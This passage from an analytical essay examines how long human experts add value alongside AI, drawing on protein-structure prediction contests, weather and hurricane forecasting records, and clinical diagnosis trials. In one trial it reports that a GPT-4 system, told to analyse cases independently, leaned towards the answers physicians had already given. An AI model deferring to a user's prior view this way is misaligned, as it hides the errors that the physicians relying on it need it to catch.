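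Zhang and colleagues tested whether AlphaFold 3 could have done as well with more attempts by generating 5,000 models of each complex with it. Among these were decent models for five of the eight targets, but using AlphaFold 3's own confidence scores, they could identify one for only two targets. Raouraoua, Lensink and Brysbaert (2025), in *Massive Sampling Strategy for Antibody–Antigen Targets in CAPRI Round 55 With MassiveFold*, had the same trouble with AlphaFold 2. They could not use its confidence score to identify the best of more than 6,000 models per target.

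The expert group's five successes, against three for its own laboratory's server, come closest here to measuring human judgement. CAPRI, a sister trial for complexes, provides a similar comparison. *Integrative Modeling in the Age of Machine Learning* (2024), by the team behind the docking program HADDOCK, reports that the team produced acceptable models for three of ten targets as an expert group and one as a server. Both results favour the experts, but a combined eight successes against four in 18 attempts is weak evidence. The expert entries may also have had more computing time.

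CAPRI's own assessment, *Protein-protein interaction prediction in the pre- and post-AlphaFold era*, concludes more definitely that human predictors still outperform AI on difficult targets, particularly those with antibodies or nucleic acids (DNA and RNA). Those predictors could also use any software, including docking programs, so the result doesn't separate their judgement from their tools. People may well have kept improving on AI predictions of antibody complexes up to 2024, but a good part of their advantage came from older physics-based programs that an automated server can also run.

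### How CASP changed the task

As single protein chains became easy to predict, CASP moved to problems where AI still did badly. The period when experts were useful alongside AI had therefore ended for single chains, but they could still be useful on the other problems. Three of these problems appeared as trial categories in 2022 and returned in 2024.

RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, also folds into complicated shapes. On the 42 RNA targets of CASP16, almost all models were poor unless a related structure could serve as a template, and deep learning did no better than traditional methods. The best group, Vfold, combined both approaches. For single RNA chains, Elofsson reports that its models averaged 0.51 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, against 0.46 for the AlphaFold 3 server. In *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, Abriata and Dal Peraro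 (2025) consider single proteins largely solved but find that work on nucleic acids still depends on templates and expert intervention.

The reverse was true for small drug-like molecules attached to proteins. AlphaFold 3, which the organisers ran for comparison, comfortably beat every group. Few groups can have benefited from it, because the public server accepted only a limited list of small molecules at the time. For almost every target, however, at least one group had an accurate model, so someone who could tell which group to trust on each target would have beaten AlphaFold 3.

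Many proteins also switch between shapes. Ten CASP16 targets had several distinct forms, and the assessors called the results for five of them partly successful. Predictors produced a highly accurate model of a previously unknown form in only one case.

CASP17, in 2026, went further by making antibodies and other immune complexes a category of their own and limiting ordinary proteins to difficult cases, such as very large ones and those with few known relatives (CASP, 2026). In its call for new structures, CASP told laboratories that a protein AlphaFold 3 models well is probably not a suitable challenge. This is a sensible way to direct research, but if the organisers select problems because AI does badly on them, an expert lead on those problems is weak evidence of how often experts help with proteins in general.

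Most entrants were still expert groups, with 195 registered alongside 74 servers. The first reported results favour automation. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes several first places for a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin, including in single chains and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel, then evaluates their models and selects one. In centaur chess, choosing between programs was part of the human's skill, but here software appears to do much of it. However, the report relies on information from the supercomputer centre, and it does not compare expert groups with servers or describe how much the team intervened.

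Researchers also work on the reverse problem, protein design, in which they decide what a protein should do and look for a sequence that will do it. Baker says that Foldit also moved from prediction to design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that proteins based on designs by a general-purpose model showed signs of binding to five different targets in laboratory tests. Researchers could specify where a protein should attach and what shape it should have, so they contributed the goal rather than corrections to the model's answer. Specialised programs helped choose which candidates to test, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models are still weak at predicting complete structures.

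### What experiments still supply

Structural biologists still determine structures by experiment, and CASP could not exist without them. For CASP16, 56 laboratories in 15 countries provided the targets. They solved 48 with X-rays, 49 with electron microscopes and two with NMR.

Predictions now help researchers build and correct experimental structures. At CASP16, an assessor compared the predicted and experimental structures with the raw data and suggested possible corrections to three of the experimental ones. *Improved AlphaFold modeling with implicit experimental information* describes a procedure that fits an AlphaFold model to an experimental map and feeds the result back into AlphaFold. The final model was better than both the original prediction and the fitted version. Foldit players also still contribute, and *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (2025)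 reports that they improved published experimental structures.

Experiments also produce the data the programs learn from. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive, holds more than 200,000 experimental structures, but it released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this shortage is the most likely reason deep learning does worse on RNA.

According to Inc. Russia, five drug companies trained OpenFold3, an open counterpart to AlphaFold 3, on 20,167 confidential structures of proteins with drug-like and other molecules attached. In a test on 1,056 structures, the share of highly accurate predictions rose from about a third to more than half. The work has not yet passed peer review, and outsiders cannot freely test the model. If the result holds, the experimenters improved the predictions considerably by supplying new data, without correcting any predictions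 themselves.

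## Weather forecasting, where forecasters added skill for decades

People kept improving computer weather forecasts for decades, longer than the record of board games would suggest. Government forecasters in the United States start from computer model output and change it where they think it is wrong. Their agencies later score both versions against the actual weather, which shows how much the forecasters contributed in each of many years.

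For most of this history, computer forecasts came from physics equations rather than a system trained on data. They can still stand for A, the performance of the machine alone, because the question is whether people improve the machine's answer by changing it.

### Three steps to a forecast

Numerical weather prediction starts from measurements of the atmosphere. A computer divides the air into a three-dimensional grid and calculates in short time steps how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture will change. The American Global Forecast System (GFS) and the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts both work this way. Forecasting centres also run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. This set of runs is called an ensemble, and its average usually has a smaller error than a single run.

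The second step is statistical post-processing, which corrects errors that a model keeps making. By 1973, according to Dallavalle and Dagostaro (2004), the US National Weather Service had adopted Model Output Statistics, or MOS. This method uses past cases to learn how a model's output relates to the weather that followed at a particular place. A simpler method keeps a running estimate of the model's bias at each point on the map:

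new bias = (1 − w) × old bias + w × latest error

In 2012, the Weather Prediction Center, the U.S. office that forecasts rain and temperature nationwide, gave the latest error a weight, w, of 0.02. Suppose the old estimate was that a model ran 3 degrees too warm in some valley, and today it is 5 degrees too warm. The new estimate is 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 5, or 3.04 degrees, which the program subtracts from the next forecast.

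The forecaster does the last step in producing a forecast. At the Center, forecasters drew lines of equal rainfall by hand, relying on current observations for the first 6 to 12 hours and almost entirely on their own blends of models beyond 36 hours. For temperature, they gave each model a weight on screen and could then edit the result at any of 448 places.

### Scoring the forecasters

Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) compared these forecasts with the automated ones in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*. Their main measure for rain was the threat score for at least an inch in 24 hours. This score is the number of grid squares where both the forecast and the actual rainfall reached an inch, divided by the number where at least one of them did.

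Suppose a forecast predicts an inch of rain on 50 squares, and an inch falls on 50 squares, 20 of which were in the forecast. The forecast has 20 hits, 30 false alarms and 30 misses, so its score is 20/80, or 0.25. With 25 hits, the score would be 25/75, or 0.33.

The real scores were close to these. For the first day ahead, the GFS scored 0.14 in 1993 and 0.25 in 2012, and over those two decades the forecasters beat it by 20% to 40%. The models also tended to predict an inch of rain too rarely. Even after Novak and colleagues adjusted the amounts to remove this bias, the forecasters did significantly better than the GFS and the European model in 2011 and 2012, so they must have been better at predicting where the rain would fall.

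These are the main results for rain and for daily maximum temperature:

| Forecast | Automated rival | Years | Human forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inch of rain, day 1 | GFS and a second US model | 1993–2012 | 20–40% better |
| An inch of rain, day 1 | European model, single run | 2008–2012 | 5–15% better |
| An inch of rain, day 1 | Bias-corrected ensemble | 2012 | No significant difference |
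| Maximum temperature, days 3–7 | MOS available 8 hours earlier | 2007–2012 | 7–9% better |
| Maximum temperature, days 3–7 | MOS available 4 hours later | 2007–2012 | 4–5% better |
| Maximum temperature, days 5–7 | Bias-corrected European ensemble | 2012 | Significantly worse |

Part of the human gain came from having newer information. The forecasters' lead over MOS fell by almost half when MOS had the later data, though they still beat it despite publishing four hours earlier. However, they could also consult the European model, while this version of MOS used only the GFS, so some of the remaining lead may come from a better model rather than their judgement.

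### A lead of fourteen years, then thirteen

Novak and colleagues also converted the forecasters' gain into years of model improvement. The GFS would have needed about 13 years at its long-term rate of improvement to match the forecasters' 2012 score for rain. The model had gained 0.11 in 19 years, so 13 years would add about 0.075, which puts the forecasters near 0.325. For temperature, their lead over the more recent MOS equaled about five years of improvement.

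An earlier study made the same calculation for rain in 2001 and got 14 years. By 2012, after eleven years of better models, the gap had closed by only one year, so the 14 years should not be read as a prediction that the human advantage would end around 2015. The forecasters built on the model's output, so they improved when it did. Their scores and those of the GFS had a year-to-year correlation of 0.88.

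Extrapolating the machine's curve to a fixed human score gave the wrong answer because the human score was changing too. In temperature forecasting, the forecasters' lead over single models shrank for decades, then grew slightly in the last years of the record.

### What averaging and correction did

The forecasters lost their lead when they were compared with a corrected combination of models. The automated rain forecast in the 2012 comparison merged American, European, Canadian and British models, corrected their biases and adjusted the result for mountains. It used the same models the forecasters had and was ready about an hour before their deadline. It matched the forecasters at one inch of rain, both one day and three days ahead, and also at three inches, the amount Novak and colleagues used to represent extreme rainfall.

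The temperature result was worse for the forecasters. The bias-corrected average of the European ensemble beat their forecasts for five to seven days ahead. That ensemble was available nine hours before they issued their final forecast, and their software corrected the models' biases before they chose how to weight them. They could apparently have done better on average by giving the European ensemble all the weight and making no edits.

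There had been earlier signs of this. In *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, Baars, Mass and Albright described "consensus" MOS, which averages the MOS forecasts from two or more models. Consensus MOS had more skill than MOS from a single model and had done particularly well against people in forecasting contests. Weighing models that disagree was one of the forecaster's main skills, as comparing chess engines was for a centaur, and a simple average captured much of that skill's value.

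Novak and colleagues asked whether the superiority of human forecasts had ended, but did not claim to have settled the question. The comparison with corrected guidance covered two years and two kinds of forecast, and forecasters had only recently begun to use such guidance as their starting point. They had nearly doubled their lead over the European model's rain forecasts in five years, and might have learned to improve on the corrected guidance too. The National Weather Service has since adopted an automated National Blend of Models, and *Verification of the National Blend of Models* describes how the service regularly scores its forecasters against this blend, which is much harder to beat than a single raw model.

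People also contributed to the automated product. Staff revised the rain program's nine settings about every six weeks, based on recent results. They applied their knowledge of the models' faults to the program instead of to each day's map.

### Why the gain lasted so long

A raw weather model repeats its mistakes. Someone who has watched it for years knows that it runs too warm in a certain valley or brings rain too early with a certain wind, and can correct it without being a better forecaster than the model in general. This local knowledge was valuable until someone put it into a formula. The bias correction above makes some of these corrections with one line of arithmetic, but it removes only the average error at a place. Forecasters could still correct errors that appeared only in particular weather patterns, and some that the correction itself had introduced.

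Forecasters could also discard a model that had clearly gone wrong, such as one that produced a tropical cyclone that did not exist. An average of the models includes the false cyclone unless a person or a program removes it.

Forecasters could also improve on statistical methods in unusual weather, because those methods need many similar cases to learn from. In 2012, forecasters reduced the error of MOS temperatures by about 5% when they made small changes, and by close to 15% when they made changes of 8°F or more. These large changes were rare and usually in the right direction. This is some of the better evidence for human judgement, although it again compares forecasters with MOS and not with the corrected ensemble.

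Forecasters also learn within days whether an override was right, and the same kinds of situation recur. Novak and colleagues credited part of the recent gains to a rule that forecasters start from the best available guidance and change it only when their confidence is high. They also wanted each forecast scored faster, to help forecasters judge when to change the guidance. They repeated a warning from the meteorologist Lance Bosart that forecasters may lose the ability to recognise when to intervene as automation leaves them less to do.

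### Forecasts learned from past weather

In the 2020s, machine-learning models began to compete with physics-based ones. GraphCast and GenCast, from Google DeepMind, and AIFS, from the European Centre, use decades of past weather data to learn how the atmosphere tends to develop. GraphCast makes a single forecast, while GenCast produces an ensemble. These models run in minutes instead of the hours that physics-based models take on a supercomputer.

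*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested AI weather models on the tropical cyclones of 2025. GenCast predicted the storm's path better than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for 78% of storms, and FGN, a later DeepMind model, beat GenCast for 61%. Both AI models still predicted winds that were too weak. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) reports that AI models that make a single forecast also tend to smooth out detail, and that few studies have yet applied post-processing to AI forecasts.

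Known faults like these gave forecasters an advantage over the older models, but the faults may not last as long this time. In 2025, AIFS had practically no skill at predicting how strong a hurricane would become. In August 2026, the European Centre introduced a simple statistical correction that cut the error by a factor of three when its developers tried it on the 2025 storms.

Forecasters also help to decide which new models to trust. *AICON* (2026) reports that since September 2025 forecasters have, in their daily work, compared AICON, a machine-learned global model, with its physics-based counterpart ICON and other systems. The developers consider this essential before the model goes into full service. This helps develop the model, but it doesn't show that forecasters would improve its output afterwards.

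### Hurricane forecasters against DeepMind

Hurricanes provide the clearest recent comparison. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and maximum wind every six hours, up to five days ahead. In 2024, its forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks set accuracy records at every range (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025, *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*). In 2025, its forecasters began to use AI models, including DeepMind's.

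*Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the accuracy of the official forecasts with that of the guidance forecasters had before their deadline. The official forecast therefore represents T, and DeepMind's model is a candidate for A. The 2026 figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, as reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

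| Season | Storm track | Storm intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2025 | DeepMind slightly better up to 3 days ahead | Forecasters best at 12 hours and 4 days, otherwise about level with DeepMind |
| Eastern Pacific, 2025 | DeepMind better from 2 to 5 days ahead | Forecasters about level with the best automated combinations |
| Atlantic and Pacific, to 6 September 2026 | DeepMind better, by up to 30% at 5 days | DeepMind about level with forecasters, an automated combination ahead |

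The forecasters predicted storm tracks less accurately than DeepMind's model, one of those they consulted. For 2025, comparing them with the model that turned out best overstates the model's advantage, because they were using dozens of models and couldn't have known in June which would be most accurate by November. This objection applies less to 2026, when they already had a season of results in DeepMind's favour. The gap in five-day forecasts also seems to have grown that year.

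Forecasters had only a small advantage in predicting hurricane tracks even before DeepMind's model arrived. Over the three Atlantic seasons from 2023 to 2025, they were about as accurate as the leading automated combinations of models, one of which is little more than an average.

The best evidence that forecasters add skill comes from rapid intensification, when a storm's maximum winds increase by at least 30 knots (about 35 miles an hour) within 24 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues compared forecasts of these events using the critical success index, also called the threat score. For 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts scored higher than the models in both oceans and caught more of the events. But two of those three seasons came before the Center used AI. The comparison also covered only storms that intensified rapidly at some point, so it may have left out false alarms for storms that never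 did.

AI helped the forecasters in at least one of these cases, Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025 as a Category 5 storm, the highest category. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that DeepMind's model gave forecasters unusual confidence, about three days ahead, that Melissa would strengthen rapidly. They predicted that it would reach Category 5 when it had only just become a hurricane, which the National Hurricane Center had never done before. This case doesn't show whether the forecasters improved on the model's forecast.

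*Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (Azizi, Tam and colleagues, 2026) looks for the human contribution in the written discussion that accompanies each official forecast. The team trained programs to predict a storm's winds 24 hours ahead from 13 measurements of the storm and its surroundings. Adding the text of the discussions reduced the average error for storms of 2022 and 2023 by 10%, from 9.89 to 8.90 knots.

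The forecasters' discussions contained useful information that the 13 measurements lacked. But the forecasters had seen the full range of computer models, and they published at least three hours after the measurements. Azizi and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions for daily operations. A fairer test of judgement would check whether adding the discussions to DeepMind's forecast still reduced the error.

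### Accuracy, steadiness and warnings

Hurricane forecasters try to keep their forecasts steady as well as accurate. A computer model can move a predicted landfall back and forth every six hours, but officials cannot order, cancel and reorder an evacuation each time. Michael Lowry, who wrote the Local 10 article, says the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness. That tradeoff may explain some of DeepMind's lead in accuracy.

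For example, DeepMind's model had a much smaller average track error than the official forecast for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026. But the model's predictions jumped about before settling on an eastward shift, and Franklin thought the official forecast had homed in on the track sooner. Over 2023 to 2025, official Atlantic forecasts for four and five days ahead were also steadier than an automated combination of similar accuracy. By a measure that rewarded both accuracy and steadiness, the forecasters would have beaten that combination. This advantage may not be permanent, because a program could also learn to change its forecasts gradually.

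Forecasters also explain forecasts and issue warnings. Wallace Hogsett, the Center's science and operations officer, argued in WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026) that lives would be at greater risk without experts to evaluate the models and communicate a coherent message. Dan Brown, who heads operations there, told AFP that the specialist has become "more important than ever" (The Straits Times). They may be right, but a forecaster can be indispensable for persuading a town to evacuate without making the predicted track more accurate.

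### Dating the end

By 2012, forecasters no longer added skill to temperature forecasts five to seven days ahead, and the corrected European ensemble was more accurate than they were. For rain, 2012 is also the first year with good evidence that forecasters no longer beat the best automated product, although the two tied over so short a period that forecasters could still have had a small advantage. Either date could be too early if forecasters later learned to improve on the corrected guidance.

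No single date marks the end of forecasters' added skill in severe weather. They had stopped improving hurricane track forecasts by 2025 or 2026, or perhaps a few years earlier if one counts the automated combinations. For hurricane intensity, people and machines were about level in those two seasons. In figures up to 2025, forecasters were still better at predicting rapid intensification. Tornadoes and hail develop within hours, and forecasting them depends much more on reading radar, so these dates should not be applied to them.

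It is harder to date when models overtook forecasters working without them, because the Weather Prediction Center, like CASP, did not test people without computers. The Center's history allows a rough estimate for rain. Forecasters' scores for the first day ahead doubled between 1960 and 2012, so they must have scored about 0.16 around 1960, when computer guidance was primitive. The GFS passed that level in about 1997. A forecaster without a model in 1997 would still have had far better radar and satellite images than one in 1960, which suggests a later date. However, a better model than the GFS may have passed that level earlier.

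The complementarity period for rain was about 15 years, counting from 1997 to 2012, which is close to the figures for correspondence chess and single protein chains. For temperature, forecasters improved on automated guidance for at least 30 years up to 2012, but nobody knows how many of those years the guidance would have beaten a forecaster working without it.

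## Medical diagnosis and controlled experiments on human–AI teams

Tournaments and forecasting records show what experienced teams achieved, but they seldom compare an unaided person (H), an AI (A) and a team (T) on the same cases. Controlled experiments can measure all three directly, though usually in one short session with whoever the researchers could recruit. Some of the most careful experiments have involved doctors.

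### What 106 experiments found

For their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each one reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. Some measured accuracy and others error or quality, so the researchers converted all 370 results to a common scale, Hedges' g. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is

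g = (team's average − average of the better of human and AI) / standard deviation.

The effect size g is −0.4 if teams average 70%, the AI alone averages 74%, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. A negative value means that the team did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone.

| Experiments | Team against the better of human and AI (g) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
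| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Human stronger alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Human–AI teams beat people working alone by 0.64, but on average they did worse than the better partner, human or AI, working alone.

The split by stronger partner is evidence about how long a complementarity period lasts. As AI improves at a task, the task moves from the second row of the table to the third. If the pattern holds over time, a team would beat both partners while the human is ahead, then fall behind the AI soon after the AI takes the lead. The complementarity period would be very short or never happen.

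Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. The bird and hotel-review tasks described earlier fit this explanation. The AI was equally accurate on both, but the human–AI team beat it only on the bird task, where people were more accurate than the AI.

This seriously challenges the idea that people stay useful for years, but it doesn't establish how quickly the gain disappears. The −0.54 figure averages narrow AI leads with wide ones, so teams might still gain while the lead is small. The human score also comes from ordinary participants, many of them paid online workers, and an AI that beats them may still be well behind the best experts. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, so other ways of combining the two might do better.

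The scoring is also slightly biased against teams, because a team has to beat the higher of the human and AI averages. When those two are close, the higher one is probably inflated by chance. This matters little where the AI was far ahead.

### Deciding and creating

Teams did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something than on tasks that involved making a decision, but the gain on creative tasks rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work leaves more room for sharing the work. A person can supply the idea for a picture or a document, and the AI can fill in the routine parts.

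Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated their analysis to cover generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the results, about 9%, included a measurement of the AI alone. In these, as in the earlier analysis, the team did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the eight most unusual experiments.

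The update also found that the AI performed much better than people on deciding tasks but about as well as them on creating tasks. The advantage of creating tasks in the first analysis may therefore have had less to do with creativity than with how strong the AI was compared with people. If so, that advantage would shrink as AI gets better at creating.

AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this update. The researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage, and a second AI found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in a sample of 30. The main weakness is probably the age of the evidence, because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, and many of them must have used models that were out of date by publication.

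### Physicians with a chatbot

In the best-known medical trial, run at the end of 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from marked the final diagnosis, the alternatives, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

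The physicians' median score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Several explanations are possible. The researchers had carefully refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, while the physicians wrote their own, so some physicians may never have seen the answers that earned 92%. Others may have seen a correct suggestion and rejected it because it contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial did not test these explanations.

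*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a later trial, changed how physicians and the AI worked together. It used the same six cases and marking scheme with 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. Physicians pasted in the whole case, which mostly removed the difficulty of writing good instructions. One group saw the AI's opinion first, while the other answered first and then the AI gave its own opinion and compared the two.

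| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2023 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% or 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% or 90% |

(The paper gives both figures for the AI alone.) The new procedure brought physicians close to the AI's level but not above it. The differences between the teams and the AI were not statistically significant, and the AI's score came from only 30 answers, so the trial could have missed a gain or loss of a few points.

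When physicians answered first and then saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. However, the transcripts suggested that the AI's opinion was biased towards the answers the physician had already given, although it had been instructed to analyse the case independently. The AI cannot correct a physician's mistake if it has adopted the same mistake.

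These two trials agree about AI alone partly because they used the same six cases. There is little other evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that qualified. Only two of these measured diagnostic accuracy comparably, and their combined estimate ranged from a large loss to a very large gain. In studies that also tested the AI alone, the human–AI team did not always do better.

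AI help can also improve treatment decisions. In a trial of 92 physicians, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review. The comparison group was physicians without GPT-4, so the trial doesn't test complementarity. In a more recent rheumatology trial, by contrast, Prof. Valmed, a language model approved in Europe for medical diagnosis, saved time on each case but did not make diagnoses more accurate, MedPage Today reported in *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026).

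Newer models have probably widened the gap between AI and physicians on written cases. In a test described by Medical Economics, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while twenty internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of 302 of those cases. In another test, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians, who were handicapped by having to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Neither test included a human–AI team, but the results suggest that a physician trying to improve on AI's answers would have had to find errors in much stronger answers in 2025 than in 2023.

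In all these tests the AI also depended on human preparation. Clinicians had examined the patients, chosen what was relevant and written it up. Like the human opening books that engines used, this work may have determined the outcome of some cases before the AI began.

### How people lose the AI's advantage

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail what goes wrong when people combine their judgement with an AI's. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays. They saw only the image for some cases, and for others they also saw the AI's estimated probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

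The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, but seeing the clinical history did. The AI had no access to the history, so the radiologists had the kind of useful information of their own that a good team needs.

The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, though not as far as they should have. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was unsure. They also helped when the radiologists were unsure and did harm when the radiologists were confident.

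Agarwal and colleagues trace the harm to a second mistake, treating the AI's assessment and one's own as independent when both come from the same image. Suppose a disease has a 50% chance of being present before anyone looks at the X-ray. A shadow on the image then leads both the radiologist and the AI to put the odds at 4 to 1 in favour, or 80%. Because both estimates are based on the same shadow, the combined odds are still 4 to 1. A radiologist who raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%, counts the shadow twice, since that figure would be right only if the two estimates came from separate evidence.

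Counting the same evidence twice can make a radiologist's diagnoses worse, but giving the AI too little weight can't by itself, because even a small move towards useful information helps. The study used a 2019 AI program, so its results are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. But the mistakes are in how people weigh evidence, and a better AI doesn't automatically correct them.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe two further habits. Some people rely too much on the AI and accept its suggestions without looking further, while others distrust machines and ignore good advice. After the overtaking date, over-reliance prevents the team from doing better than the AI alone, but only wrong overrides can make the team do worse, as happened with the radiologists reading knee scans.

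Overrides also help less when the human and the AI make the same mistakes. Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of cases and an AI in 90%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 2% of cases, so someone who always knew which one to believe would be right 98% of the time. If the doctor is also wrong in every case the AI gets wrong, the limit is 90%, which is no better than the AI alone.

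Professional bodies have mostly assumed that a doctor's review makes AI safer. The American Medical Association, for example, prefers the term "augmented intelligence". *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026), which summarizes an article in the medical journal JAMA, raises the possibility that supervision sometimes lowers accuracy. The trials above support that concern, at least for average accuracy on written cases.

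### Dividing the cases

One way to avoid bad overrides is to decide in advance whether the doctor or the AI handles each case. Suppose an AI gives high-confidence answers in 80% of cases and is right in 95% of these, but in only 60% of the rest. A doctor is right in 80% of the AI's high-confidence cases and 75% of the rest.

- AI alone: 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88%
- Doctor alone: 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 75 = 79%
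- AI on its confident cases, doctor on the rest: 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 75 = 91%

The doctor is clearly worse than the AI overall but still adds three percentage points to their combined accuracy. This gain depends on the AI correctly identifying which cases are hard for it. The gain disappears once the AI reaches 75% accuracy on those cases, even if it gets no better at the others.

Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out who should read each X-ray, given the cost of radiologists' time. The best choice was usually the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. If radiologists had correctly combined the prediction with their own judgment, using both would have been best for many more cases.

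Few researchers have tested such divisions directly. The 2024 meta-analysis included only three experiments that assigned parts of the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. In the update, teams that divided the work compared better with the stronger partner working alone than teams that did not. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

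The largest test of a related design was in breast-cancer screening. In many countries, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also see the AI's findings.

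Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Cancers found between screenings were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), but that difference could be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, adds that radiologists had 44% less reading work in the AI group.

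The MASAI result is much stronger than a score on six written cases, because the researchers followed real patients for two years. Radiologists with AI found more cancers, with less work, than pairs of radiologists without it. But MASAI had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

AI's accuracy at reading mammograms may no longer be rising quickly. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Among cancers that appeared only later, the share stayed at about 45%. Several other AI systems had almost the same overall accuracy on Norwegian data, and the researchers suggest that AI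 alone may be near its limit. How it is combined with radiologists would then matter more. However, the remaining cancers may barely show on the image, and radiologists would then miss them too.

Another design keeps the human and the AI from influencing each other. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, the AI acted as a third reader beside two radiologists who could not see its results. If its score for a mammogram was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), this worked better than the usual two readers. The people in the discussion saw every such warning, though they could still reject a correct one.

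Zöller, Berger and colleagues removed the final human decision. They combined diagnoses that physicians and language models had made separately, using more than 2,000 written cases and 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians. The mixed groups made the most accurate diagnoses, according to UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* summary of the study, which was published in June 2025. This is the clearest medical example of complementarity here. The physician's role changes to giving an independent answer, and nobody has to decide whether to overrule the AI. The method can work as long as physicians and AI make different mistakes, even if the physicians make more of them.

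### Would expert teams do better?

An obvious objection to these experiments is that most participants were new to working with AI. Centaur chess players had practised with their engines for years, and the best won tournaments through that skill. Centaurs would also have looked weak in a tournament full of players new to engines. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, only 8 of the 50 physicians used a chatbot every week. In the trial on treatment decisions, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 24% did.

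Some results support the objection. Physicians in the first trial who used chatbots more than once a month scored about 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, while those who used chatbots less gained nothing. The groups were so small that the true effect for the more frequent users could lie anywhere from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 16. The 2026 update also found that online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did. Everett and colleagues' procedure improved results within an hour, which suggests that poor working methods caused part of the earlier failure.

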